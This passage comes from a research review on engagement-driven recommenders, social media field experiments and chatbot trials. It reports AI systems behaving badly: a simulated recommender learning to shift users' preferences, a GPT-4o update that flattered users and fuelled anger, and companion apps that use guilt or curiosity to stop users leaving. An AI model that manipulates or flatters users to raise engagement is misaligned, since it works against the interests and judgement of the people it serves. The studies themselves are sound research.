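The woman could try to correct the system herself by refusing to watch what she does not value. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends Kleinberg and colleagues' model to ask when this is worth the effort. In one example, a man wants calm music while he works but also loves a singer whose songs distract him and keep him listening for longer. If he plays her songs whenever they come up, the system will keep offering them. If he refuses them, the system learns to offer other music, but he misses songs he would have enjoyed.

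Suppose that most other listeners prefer the singer, so that the system offers her by default. Shirali shows that the man will refuse her songs only if he looks far enough ahead:

$$\text{horizon} > \frac{r_{\text{calm}}}{r_{\text{calm}} - r_{\text{singer}}},$$

where $r$ is the benefit he gets from each kind of music and the horizon is roughly the number of future recommendations he takes into account. If calm music is worth 10 to him and the singer 8, he has to look more than five recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth 9.5, he has to look more than 20 ahead, although he also loses less by giving in. If he is more short-sighted than that, he adapts to the system instead of the other way round.

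A button for showing disinterest would make this easier, even if it is slightly annoying. Suppose pressing it reduces his benefit by 1 and the singer holds his attention for twice as long as calm music. With benefits of 10 and 8, the horizon he needs falls from 5 to 3.5, because he can send a clear signal without refusing her songs every time.

### Creators who compete for engagement

The models so far treat content as fixed, but the people who make videos and posts learn what the platform rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can attract engagement in two ways. They can improve the quality of their work, which benefits users but takes more effort, or add tricks such as sensational headlines, which harm users. The platform recommends whatever gets the most engagement, but users reject anything that is worse for them than doing something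 else.

In one version, a user's welfare is the quality of an item minus its tricks plus 1, and engagement is quality plus tricks. If tricks cost nothing, a creator who puts no effort into quality can add 1 unit of tricks before users leave, for an engagement of 1. A creator who raises quality to 0.5 can add 1.5 units of tricks, for an engagement of 2. The second creator wins the recommendation, but the user's welfare is zero in both cases because the extra tricks cancel out the extra quality.

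If the platform recommended items at random instead, creators in this example would have no reason to invest in quality or tricks, and the user's welfare would be 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove more generally that when all users are alike and would benefit from even the most basic content, ranking by engagement leaves them worse off than random recommendation does. When there are two kinds of users who differ in how well they tolerate tricks, either method can leave users better off overall.

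In the selection formula, choosing by want did worse than chance only if the clips with the most pull tended to be the worst. In this model, it does worse because creators respond to what the platform rewards. Immorlica and colleagues show that their model also covers moreish video feeds like those Kleinberg and colleagues describe, with moreishness as the trick. The user can end up with nothing even if the platform never experiments with moreish content, because creators experiment with it themselves.

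The model also implies that better content should carry more tricks, since only good content can carry many without driving people away. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated how angry each tweet's author seemed. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological ones. This is weak support because the researchers used likes to measure quality, and people may like a tweet precisely because it is angry.

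### Systems that change what people want

A system can also raise engagement by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. They compared a short-sighted recommender, built to satisfy users at each step, with one that used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to maximize engagement over the long run. They scored the recommendations against users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

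| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards a narrow range of preferences. What it showed them had slightly negative value by their original preferences. Adding the other two standards to its objective prevented most of this, but reduced engagement by about 30%.

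The researchers designed the simulation so that the system could increase engagement by changing users' preferences. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The experiment therefore shows that a system can learn to shift preferences when doing so increases engagement, without anyone programming it to. It does not show how often real recommenders can increase engagement this way.

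These shifts raise a different problem from moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues' viewer watches things she does not want on reflection, but a user whose preferences have shifted may want them wholeheartedly. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, that user may be doing very well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a general mathematical framework for cases where an event can be good by a person's earlier preferences and bad by her later ones. It also shows that existing methods for making AI follow human preferences may reward a system for influencing those preferences in questionable ways.

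Later work has looked for ways to limit a system's influence on people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a cap on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. Choosing the baseline also requires a value judgement, because it depends on the person's culture and stage of life. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) show mathematically that people who know a system is influencing them can limit unwanted changes in their opinions by consuming less, while still getting some benefit from the content.

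### If the reflective self is wrong

Kleinberg and colleagues' model counts only what the reflective self values. An unwanted item lowers the user's welfare by the full $W$, even if she laughs at it. If the enjoyment were worth 0.6 per item and counted towards her welfare, the 20-item session that had zero net value would be worth 6. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two conflicting sets of preferences. They favour the reflective set, as many people would after an evening of scrolling, but this choice does not follow from the mathematics.

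The model also assumes that the reflective self can accurately estimate how much she will get out of a session, and Shirali's assumes that users know how much they benefit from each kind of content. The research on forecasting gives reason to doubt both. Suppose that she overestimates the welfare of a session by an amount $e$. She will open the app as long as $S + e$ is not negative, so a platform that keeps making its content more moreish can continue until $S = -e$. With $W = 1$, $q = 0.9$ and a true value of 2 per item, her forecast has the following effect:

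| Value per item she expects | Longest session she accepts | Her welfare in that session |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −10 |

If the user forecasts accurately, the most engaging content leaves her no worse off than if she had never opened the app. If her forecasts are too optimistic, the most engaging content harms her and she keeps coming back. The same happens if she judges the items correctly but expects to watch only half as many unwanted ones as she actually will. A pessimistic user avoids this harm because she quits while the sessions are still worthwhile, but she could also stay away from an app that would have been good for her.

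Experience might correct her forecast, since she can use the app every evening. But if she remembers those evenings as better than they were, she could make the same mistake after each visit, and her return the next evening would show only what she expected from the app.

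## Field studies of social media and recommender systems

The viewer who keeps watching clips she doesn't want comes from a mathematical model. To find out whether real users behave like her, researchers have asked people whether they want what their feeds show them, paid them to use social media less, and offered them the chance to switch an app off for everyone they know. They have also compared how much people want to use social media with how much they enjoy it. People might use an app more than is good for them because of cues, habit, a mistaken forecast or pressure from other users, and no single study can detect all four.

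### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

In early 2023, Twitter's main feed ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for instance by replying or lingering for at least two minutes. Users could switch to a feed of the newest tweets from the accounts they followed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the two feeds for 806 American users that February. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from the ranked feed while hiding them from the user, and the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from Twitter's servers. They then showed each user the tweets in random order and asked what emotions each tweet's author was expressing, how the tweet made the user feel, and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

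The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| User's judgement | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| The author is angry | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| The tweet makes me angry | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| I want to see tweets like this | 0.06 | −0.18 |

Experiments inside Twitter had already found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But people wanted the tweets it selected only slightly more than the newest ones, and they wanted the political tweets it selected less. Among political tweets, those that attract people most strongly may tend to be the least valuable.

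The users had just read the tweets they were judging, so a mistaken forecast is an unlikely explanation. The audit is mainly evidence about cue-driven use, because an angry tweet can draw a reply from someone who would rather not have seen it. But Milli and colleagues did not record how users responded to the tweets they judged. A tweet can also be unwanted without being bad for the reader, since some people think they ought to follow news that upsets them. The ranked tweets made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier (by 0.12 standard deviations).

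The researchers also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking. The drop in hostility came almost entirely from fewer attacks on the user's own political side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking, so what people say they want has biases too.

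The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured each feed at a single moment. Over time, ranking also influences whom people follow and what authors write, so it may already have made the newest tweets angrier.

In a second study, described in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and their colleagues surveyed 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, including humility and hedonism. They then scored the posts in each user's feeds against the same values. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed than posts that matched them. Bernstein's explanation is that people sometimes respond to a post out of anger, and the platform treats the response as a desire for more. Reading something that conflicts with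 your values can still do you good, so a post's fit with a user's values is a less direct measure of welfare than whether the user says they want to see it.

### Paying people to cut down

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure how much social media use goes beyond what people would choose in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%.

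After the payments ended, this group still used the apps less than the control group did, by 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the next three. One would expect this if use is partly a habit, so that scrolling today makes a person more likely to scroll tomorrow. Another possible explanation is that a mistaken forecast had kept people scrolling until they discovered that they enjoyed their evenings more without the apps, but the effect of that discovery should not fade within weeks.

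The participants knew about the habit but hardly acted on it. They correctly predicted that the payments would have a lasting effect, and they knew three weeks in advance that the payments were coming. Someone who took the habit into account would have started cutting down at once, to make the paid weeks easier. The participants cut down only slightly, if at all, before the payments began, by about 12% of what the researchers' model implies for such a person.

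To measure self-control, the researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override it on the spot. The tool was optional, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept them until the last weeks of the experiment. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which makes little sense unless they expected to want more screen time later than they now thought wise.

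Allcott and colleagues used a model to estimate from these results how much use comes from self-control problems. They assumed that the limits removed these problems completely, so the problems directly added 22 minutes of use a day. But using an app less today also weakens the habit, which reduces use tomorrow. Once this effect has built up, the model implies that removing self-control problems would cut use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. If the woman with the phone were average, about 19 minutes of her hour would be scrolling that she would have ruled out beforehand. The 31% estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds to price, although most of the alternatives the researchers tried gave a larger share.

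People's errors in forecasting their own use explain little of this. The control group underestimated their future use by only about six minutes a day, so most people seem to know roughly how much they will scroll. They may still be wrong about how much they will enjoy it, which the researchers did not ask them to predict. The experiment also cannot distinguish the pull of a cue from ordinary impatience, since both can make someone use an app more than she planned. Like Kleinberg and colleagues' model, it treats what people plan to do, rather than what they end up doing, as the guide to what is good for them.

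The volunteers were not typical Americans, and the surveys helped them choose limits that matched their ideal screen time, so a limit tool that people have to find in their phone's settings would probably have a smaller effect. The data also come from the first year of the pandemic, before short videos became as popular as they are now.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

If people use an app more than is good for them, they might feel better when they stop. In an experiment by Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow (2020), people who stayed off Facebook for four weeks reported slightly higher well-being. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a test about 20 times as large, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who each spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform.

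The researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. The others got $25 for staying off for the first week only. Because everyone took a break, joining a study about quitting should not by itself explain any difference between the groups. After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

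The table compares the results with those of the earlier experiments. Each experiment used its own index of well-being, and the improvements are in standard deviations.

| Experiment | What people did | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook study of 2020 | Left Facebook for four weeks | 0.09 |
| *Digital Addiction* | Cut down on six apps for money | 0.09 |
| *Digital Addiction* | Could set time limits | 0.04 |
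| Election study | Left Facebook for five extra weeks | 0.06 |
| Election study | Left Instagram for five extra weeks | 0.04 |

These effects are small. Those in the election study are equivalent to about four people in a hundred going from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Both results of 0.04 are uncertain, because the time-limit result was not statistically significant and the Instagram result lost its significance once the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested. In *Digital Addiction*, the people paid to cut down mostly reported better concentration and less distraction, with no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

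Some people may benefit more than average. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.11 standard deviations, while the effects for men and older women were less than half as large and could have been due to chance. On Facebook, people over 35 seemed to benefit most. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the results need confirming.

Among participants in the election study who let the researchers track their phones, those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. The study therefore mainly compared one app with others, and it provides little evidence of how people would feel if they spent that time offline, such as reading a novel.

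Fewer than 1% of the people invited to the election study completed it, and participants had agreed to leave the platform for $25 a week. The people who would miss the platforms most probably did not take part. But even these participants would normally have kept using the platform, and on average they felt slightly better without it, so their use did not reliably show how it affected their mood. Cues, habit, mistaken forecasts or social pressure could explain this result, as could good reasons for using Facebook that are unrelated to mood, such as organising a street party.

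### Staying because everyone else does

People in the election study left while their friends stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a value on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, both alone and together with other students.

The students had a financial reason to answer honestly. To find out how much a student would need to be paid to leave the platform by herself, the researchers told her they might later make her a randomly chosen offer, which she would get only if it was at least the price she had named. For the questions about leaving together, they said they would switch off the accounts of all participating students at a university if they could recruit two-thirds of its students. The table gives average answers from students who used the platform.

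| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when the others have been paid to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

The last row suggests that the average user would be better off if nobody on campus had TikTok, although an economist who saw only the first row would conclude that TikTok makes its users better off. The two rows are consistent. Suppose that a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to a student. Using TikTok while everyone else does is then worth −$24 to her. Since she would need $55 to give it up alone, being the only one without it must be worth −24 − 55 = −$79. She keeps using TikTok because quitting alone would leave her even worse off.

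Users disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave for four weeks, so many others valued having the platforms around. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it. The difference may be partly because four weeks without an app is a much smaller change than a world without it.

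Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with navigation apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or enjoyed the idea of switching off other people's phones. Students still placed a clearly positive value on having those apps around. The researchers also asked users who wished a platform did not exist why they kept using it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. Fewer gave addiction as their reason.

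This is evidence of social pressure, and a student who gives in to it is not necessarily making a mistake. Her desire to open Instagram correctly indicates that she is better off with it while her friends are there, but not that it has improved her life. She might still be overestimating how left out she would feel without it, as people overestimate how unhappy a break-up will make them. Bursztyn and colleagues accept that misperceptions could be part of the explanation.

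A time-limit tool would do little for this student, since her problem is what other people are doing. The experiments in which people left individually may also understate what they would gain by leaving together. How far this applies beyond students is unknown. Only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to join the deactivation study, and women were overrepresented.

### Wanting to check and enjoying it

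The experiments so far measured use, mood and money, but none measured wanting and enjoyment separately. In *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, Ihssen and Wadsley (2021) used questionnaires to measure both, to test whether heavy use of social media resembles addiction as Robinson and Berridge describe it. Most of their 358 participants were students at Durham University. A group of 240 participants rated statements about wanting, such as that seeing their phone gave them a strong desire to check social media, and about liking, such as that using it gave them pleasure.

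The two sets of ratings were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.22. They also differed in how well they predicted use:

| Correlation with | Wanting | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent per day | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| How often people check | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Problematic use | 0.63 | −0.04 |

People who reported more problematic social media use also said that the logos of Facebook, Instagram and similar sites made them want to check those sites. Problematic use included giving up other activities, failing to cut down and checking social media while driving.

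The wording of the questions produces some of this apparent wanting without liking. One statement about wanting was that the person needed to check social media before going to bed, which overlaps with how often they check. Two of the statements about problematic use also overlapped with wanting, because they mentioned urges or restlessness. Liking had no such overlap with the measures of use, so its link to use was bound to look weaker. But the overlap does not explain why people who enjoy social media more hardly check it more often. If enjoyment were the main reason for checking, they should check noticeably more.

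The study bears more directly on cue-driven use than the others do, but it recorded people's answers only once, so it cannot show that wanting grew over time while liking stayed the same, as incentive sensitization would predict. Later work by the same researchers complicates the comparison with drugs. *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward* (Wadsley and Ihssen, 2022) measured how readily people are automatically drawn to images of social media. Most users showed this tendency, but it was no stronger in those with more problematic use. Reported wanting was again related to problematic use. Since incentive salience can operate without awareness, one would expect the automatic measure to detect it at least as well as a questionnaire.

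In another experiment, 51 moderate to heavy social media users cut their use sharply for a week (Wadsley and Ihssen, 2023, *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*). They showed no general pattern of withdrawal, and their desire to use social media did not increase. This counts against the idea that ordinary users scroll to relieve withdrawal. It counts less against the idea that cues make them scroll, because Robinson and Berridge's theory does not depend on withdrawal.

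### Users who gain

In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, about 42% of participants did not want to change their phone use. Most said their phone made their life better, and 19% said it made it worse. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief about the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day to social media use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so the average of 48 minutes describes neither group well.

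The brief also estimates the cost of overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year for all American users. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. A person can spend too long on an app and still be better off for having it. But estimates of a platform's worth usually rest on how much people would have to be paid to leave while others stay. By that method, TikTok appeared to be worth $55 a month to students who would pay to be rid of it.

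How people use social media may matter more than how long they use it. *Taking a break* describes a study in which software recorded how long 78 people spent on social networks. Time spent was unrelated to how satisfied they were with their lives or how good they felt. People who used the networks more actively reported more positive feelings (a correlation of 0.35) and somewhat greater life satisfaction (0.21), but this may be because cheerful people post more. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard methods for interpreting correlations to their own data on Facebook and Instagram, the results differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions.

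Personalization can also help people find what they want. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues that compared personalized rankings with a single bestseller list for everyone. Personalized rankings left consumers substantially better off, though some gained much more than others. The use of a bestseller list suggests that people were shopping and could stop once they found something to buy. If so, the result is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that engagement is a good guide when content is not very moreish, and we can infer little from it about endless feeds.

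### Lawsuits over addictive design

Thousands of lawsuits allege that social media companies deliberately designed their platforms to be addictive. Allcott and colleagues report that in March 2026 a jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google liable for doing so. A verdict about one plaintiff does not prove the claims in the other lawsuits or show how much of other people's use is harmful or unwanted.

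The experiments cannot show intent either. If 31% of use comes from self-control problems, a company might have aimed for that, or it might have resulted from repeatedly keeping whichever version of the feed held people longest. The lawsuits and the public debate are largely about children and teenagers, while the participants in *Digital Addiction* were adults with an average age of 34. The effects were similar among those under 30, but the youngest were 18.

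In 2019, US Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned infinite scroll and autoplay and limited people to 30 minutes of social media a day unless they chose otherwise. The time-limit experiment gives some reason to think that limits reduce unwanted use, at least when people set their own. None of these experiments switched off autoplay or infinite scroll, so they cannot show how much use either feature causes.

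## Trials of conversational AI

Researchers can rarely redesign a social media feed, so most of the field experiments compared using an app with using it less. Chatbots are easier to study because researchers can build versions of a chatbot that differ mainly in one trait, such as warmth or flattery, and randomly assign people to them. They can then ask participants over several weeks how much they like the chatbot and how much they want to keep using it.

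### How chatbots learn from what people want

Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text and train it further on people's reactions to its replies. In one common method, people see two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to score replies so that the scores fit these choices, usually by assuming that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}},$$

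where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores. If 73% of people prefer reply A, its score is about 1 point higher than B's. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A's score is the same whether people preferred it because it was accurate or because it flattered them.

People who compare two replies have already read both, so they don't have to guess how pleasant each is to read. But if one reply encourages a woman to leave her job, she still has to guess how leaving would turn out.

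Developers can also train a model on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give its replies, or reward replies that keep people talking or bring them back the next day. Of these signals, continued use is the most similar to the watch time used to train video feeds.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the mix. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal,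 which had been limiting flattery.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user feedback for the rest, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6, but if the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

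Before releasing the update, OpenAI also tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check because the model had been learning from other users' approval, and flattery could influence both. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, who used to work there, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. OpenAI still says such data is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

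OpenAI mentions looking at usage patterns when it tests a finished model, but doesn't mention using them as a training signal. Choosing between finished models by how much people use them can still favour whatever keeps people talking, as happens when a platform compares two versions of a feed in this way.

### Flattery over three weeks

Many people prefer a flattering chatbot, as the users who liked the GPT-4o update did. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged their views. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one. These people were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say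 that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who trained a chatbot on these choices would make it more flattering.

In a longer trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of the three chatbots or to a group that had no conversations. Participants assigned a chatbot discussed personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers picked topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

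People who used the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations than people who used the other two, and they felt more understood as the weeks went on. Their liking did not fade, so this is not a case of wanting without liking. But they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral chatbot were (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They spent as much time with others as before, and their general mood was no different.

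Ibrahim and colleagues think the flattering chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People felt less understood by the chatbot than by other people, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot and 0.13 with the flattering one. The loss of satisfaction was small, and people may have judged the same friendships more harshly rather than seen them get worse. Even so, people's enjoyment of these conversations was a poor guide to how the chatbot would affect the rest of their social lives.

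### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

Researchers at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran the largest test of whether wanting and liking separate in chatbot users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and personal experiences, and shows interest in the user as a friend would.

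A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers used pairs of warm and cold replies to find one fixed list, called a steering vector, that makes the model's replies warmer when added to its internal numbers and colder when subtracted. They made five versions of Meta's Llama model, from very cold to very warm, by adding or subtracting all or half of the vector, or leaving it out. Simulated users had little effect on the steered model when they asked it to change its manner, but they could easily override a written instruction to be warm. Warmer versions also flattered users more.

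The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned each to one version of a conversational AI. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics and half debated government policy. In a separate study, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

The table shows how much higher the two warm versions scored than the two cold ones on scales from 0 to 100. The last four rows give averages over the month or ratings from the end of it.

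| Rating | Advantage of warm versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | 11 |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | 6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

With each conversation, people rated the warm versions less engaging by an average of 0.17 points, which added up to only about 3 points out of 100 over the month, and the cold versions more engaging by 0.19 points. More than half of the narrowing between the two therefore came from people growing more engaged by the cold versions, which had seemed dull at first. Developers who train a chatbot by comparing replies after a single conversation will overestimate how much people will prefer warmth a month later.

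The moderately warm version was the most engaging and produced the strongest attachment, while the warmest put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 lay about halfway between the unaltered Llama and the moderately warm version.

After four weeks, the warm versions had done no more than the cold ones for people's emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). The margins of error rule out a benefit of more than about 0.1 standard deviations. Warmth therefore added little or nothing, but because both groups used a chatbot, this comparison does not show whether talking to chatbots affects health.

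People who discussed personal matters with the chatbot found it more engaging at first than those who debated policy, and they came to rely on it more, but their emotional health was slightly worse at the end (by 0.06 standard deviations). It was about the same as that of people who had talked to a chatbot only once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than suffered harm.

### Whether people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less

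Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each participant changed over the four weeks. They measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by sadness that the week's conversations were over.

| | Sadness rose | Sadness fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23% of participants whose sadness rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency. In 63% of participants, sadness and liking moved in the same direction. If the two had been unrelated, about 28% of participants would have shown rising sadness with falling liking (the 41% whose liking fell multiplied by the 68% whose sadness rose). The actual share was lower, so wanting and liking, measured this way, tended to change together.

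The 23% also includes people who used the cold versions. To estimate the effect of warmth, the researchers compared the warm and cold groups and found one extra case of the split for every 23 people given a warm version. (The two figures match by coincidence.) This implies that roughly 25% of people with a warm chatbot showed the split, against 21% with a cold one. The evidence for a difference is moderate, because the researchers tested only for an increase ($p = 0.025$), and a test for a change in either direction would have given a value of about 0.05. The difference was larger, at one extra case for every 11 people, when they compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot with those who debated policy with a cold one.

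Sadness at parting probably does not measure what Berridge means by "wanting". A person can be sad that a holiday is over without feeling drawn to take another. Sadness also rose mostly in the final week, when the daily conversations were about to end for good, so people had a reason to be sadder even if they felt no more drawn to the chatbot than before.

Participants were instructed and paid to talk to the chatbot, so the researchers could not observe them seeking it out. The closest measure of this came at the end, when people could leave at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and the share was not significantly higher for the warm versions than for the cold ones. Each week, the researchers also asked whether people wished they could talk to the AI between sessions, which sounds more like craving. But they combined the answers with those to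 a question about acting on the AI's advice, and the warm versions raised the combined score by only 2.7 points.

The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the higher odds might come from differences between the participants rather than growing attachment. The comparisons between warm and cold versions don't have this weakness.

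The result about intentions is the most useful for judging desire. Participants randomly assigned a warm chatbot came to want AI companionship more than the others did, although it had done no more for their health. Their stronger desire is therefore weak evidence that companionship would benefit them. It may still reflect enjoyment, since they found the warm versions slightly more engaging until the end of the trial. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, by Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, argues more generally that people's preferences develop partly through their relationships with AI systems. Carroll and colleagues had found a similar shift in preferences, but only in simulated users.

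In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use and found descriptions that sound more like craving. Because the researchers looked for such accounts, the entries cannot show how common the problem is. In a small trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming, which gives some reason not to assume that chatbot addiction is common.

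### Replies that keep people from leaving

Some companion apps try to keep a conversation going when the user says goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified the app's reply. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of these replies used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure to delay the user. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz.

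The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The chatbot answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five replies taken from the apps. Participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's answer to the goodbye | Further messages | Extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
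| Has "one more thing" to say first | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Says that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

Participants also rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" reply, and anger helped explain why all five replies got more messages. Enjoyment explained none of the increases. Participants rated enjoyment by how much fun it would be to continue, so these ratings measured predicted utility. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply again made people stay longer and raised their curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100. However, they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than people who got an ordinary farewell.

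This resembles the irrational kind of miswanting, in which people want something more than they expect to enjoy it. But a curious person may want the answer for its own sake, as the man with the informer father wants the truth. Here, though, the chatbot created the curiosity by hinting at something it had not yet said, so the desire is poor evidence that the answer was worth having.

Some of the extra messages did not show a desire to stay. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing after one of the five replies. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings. A system that learned from the number of messages would count a polite excuse, an angry protest and a sincere question as equal successes.

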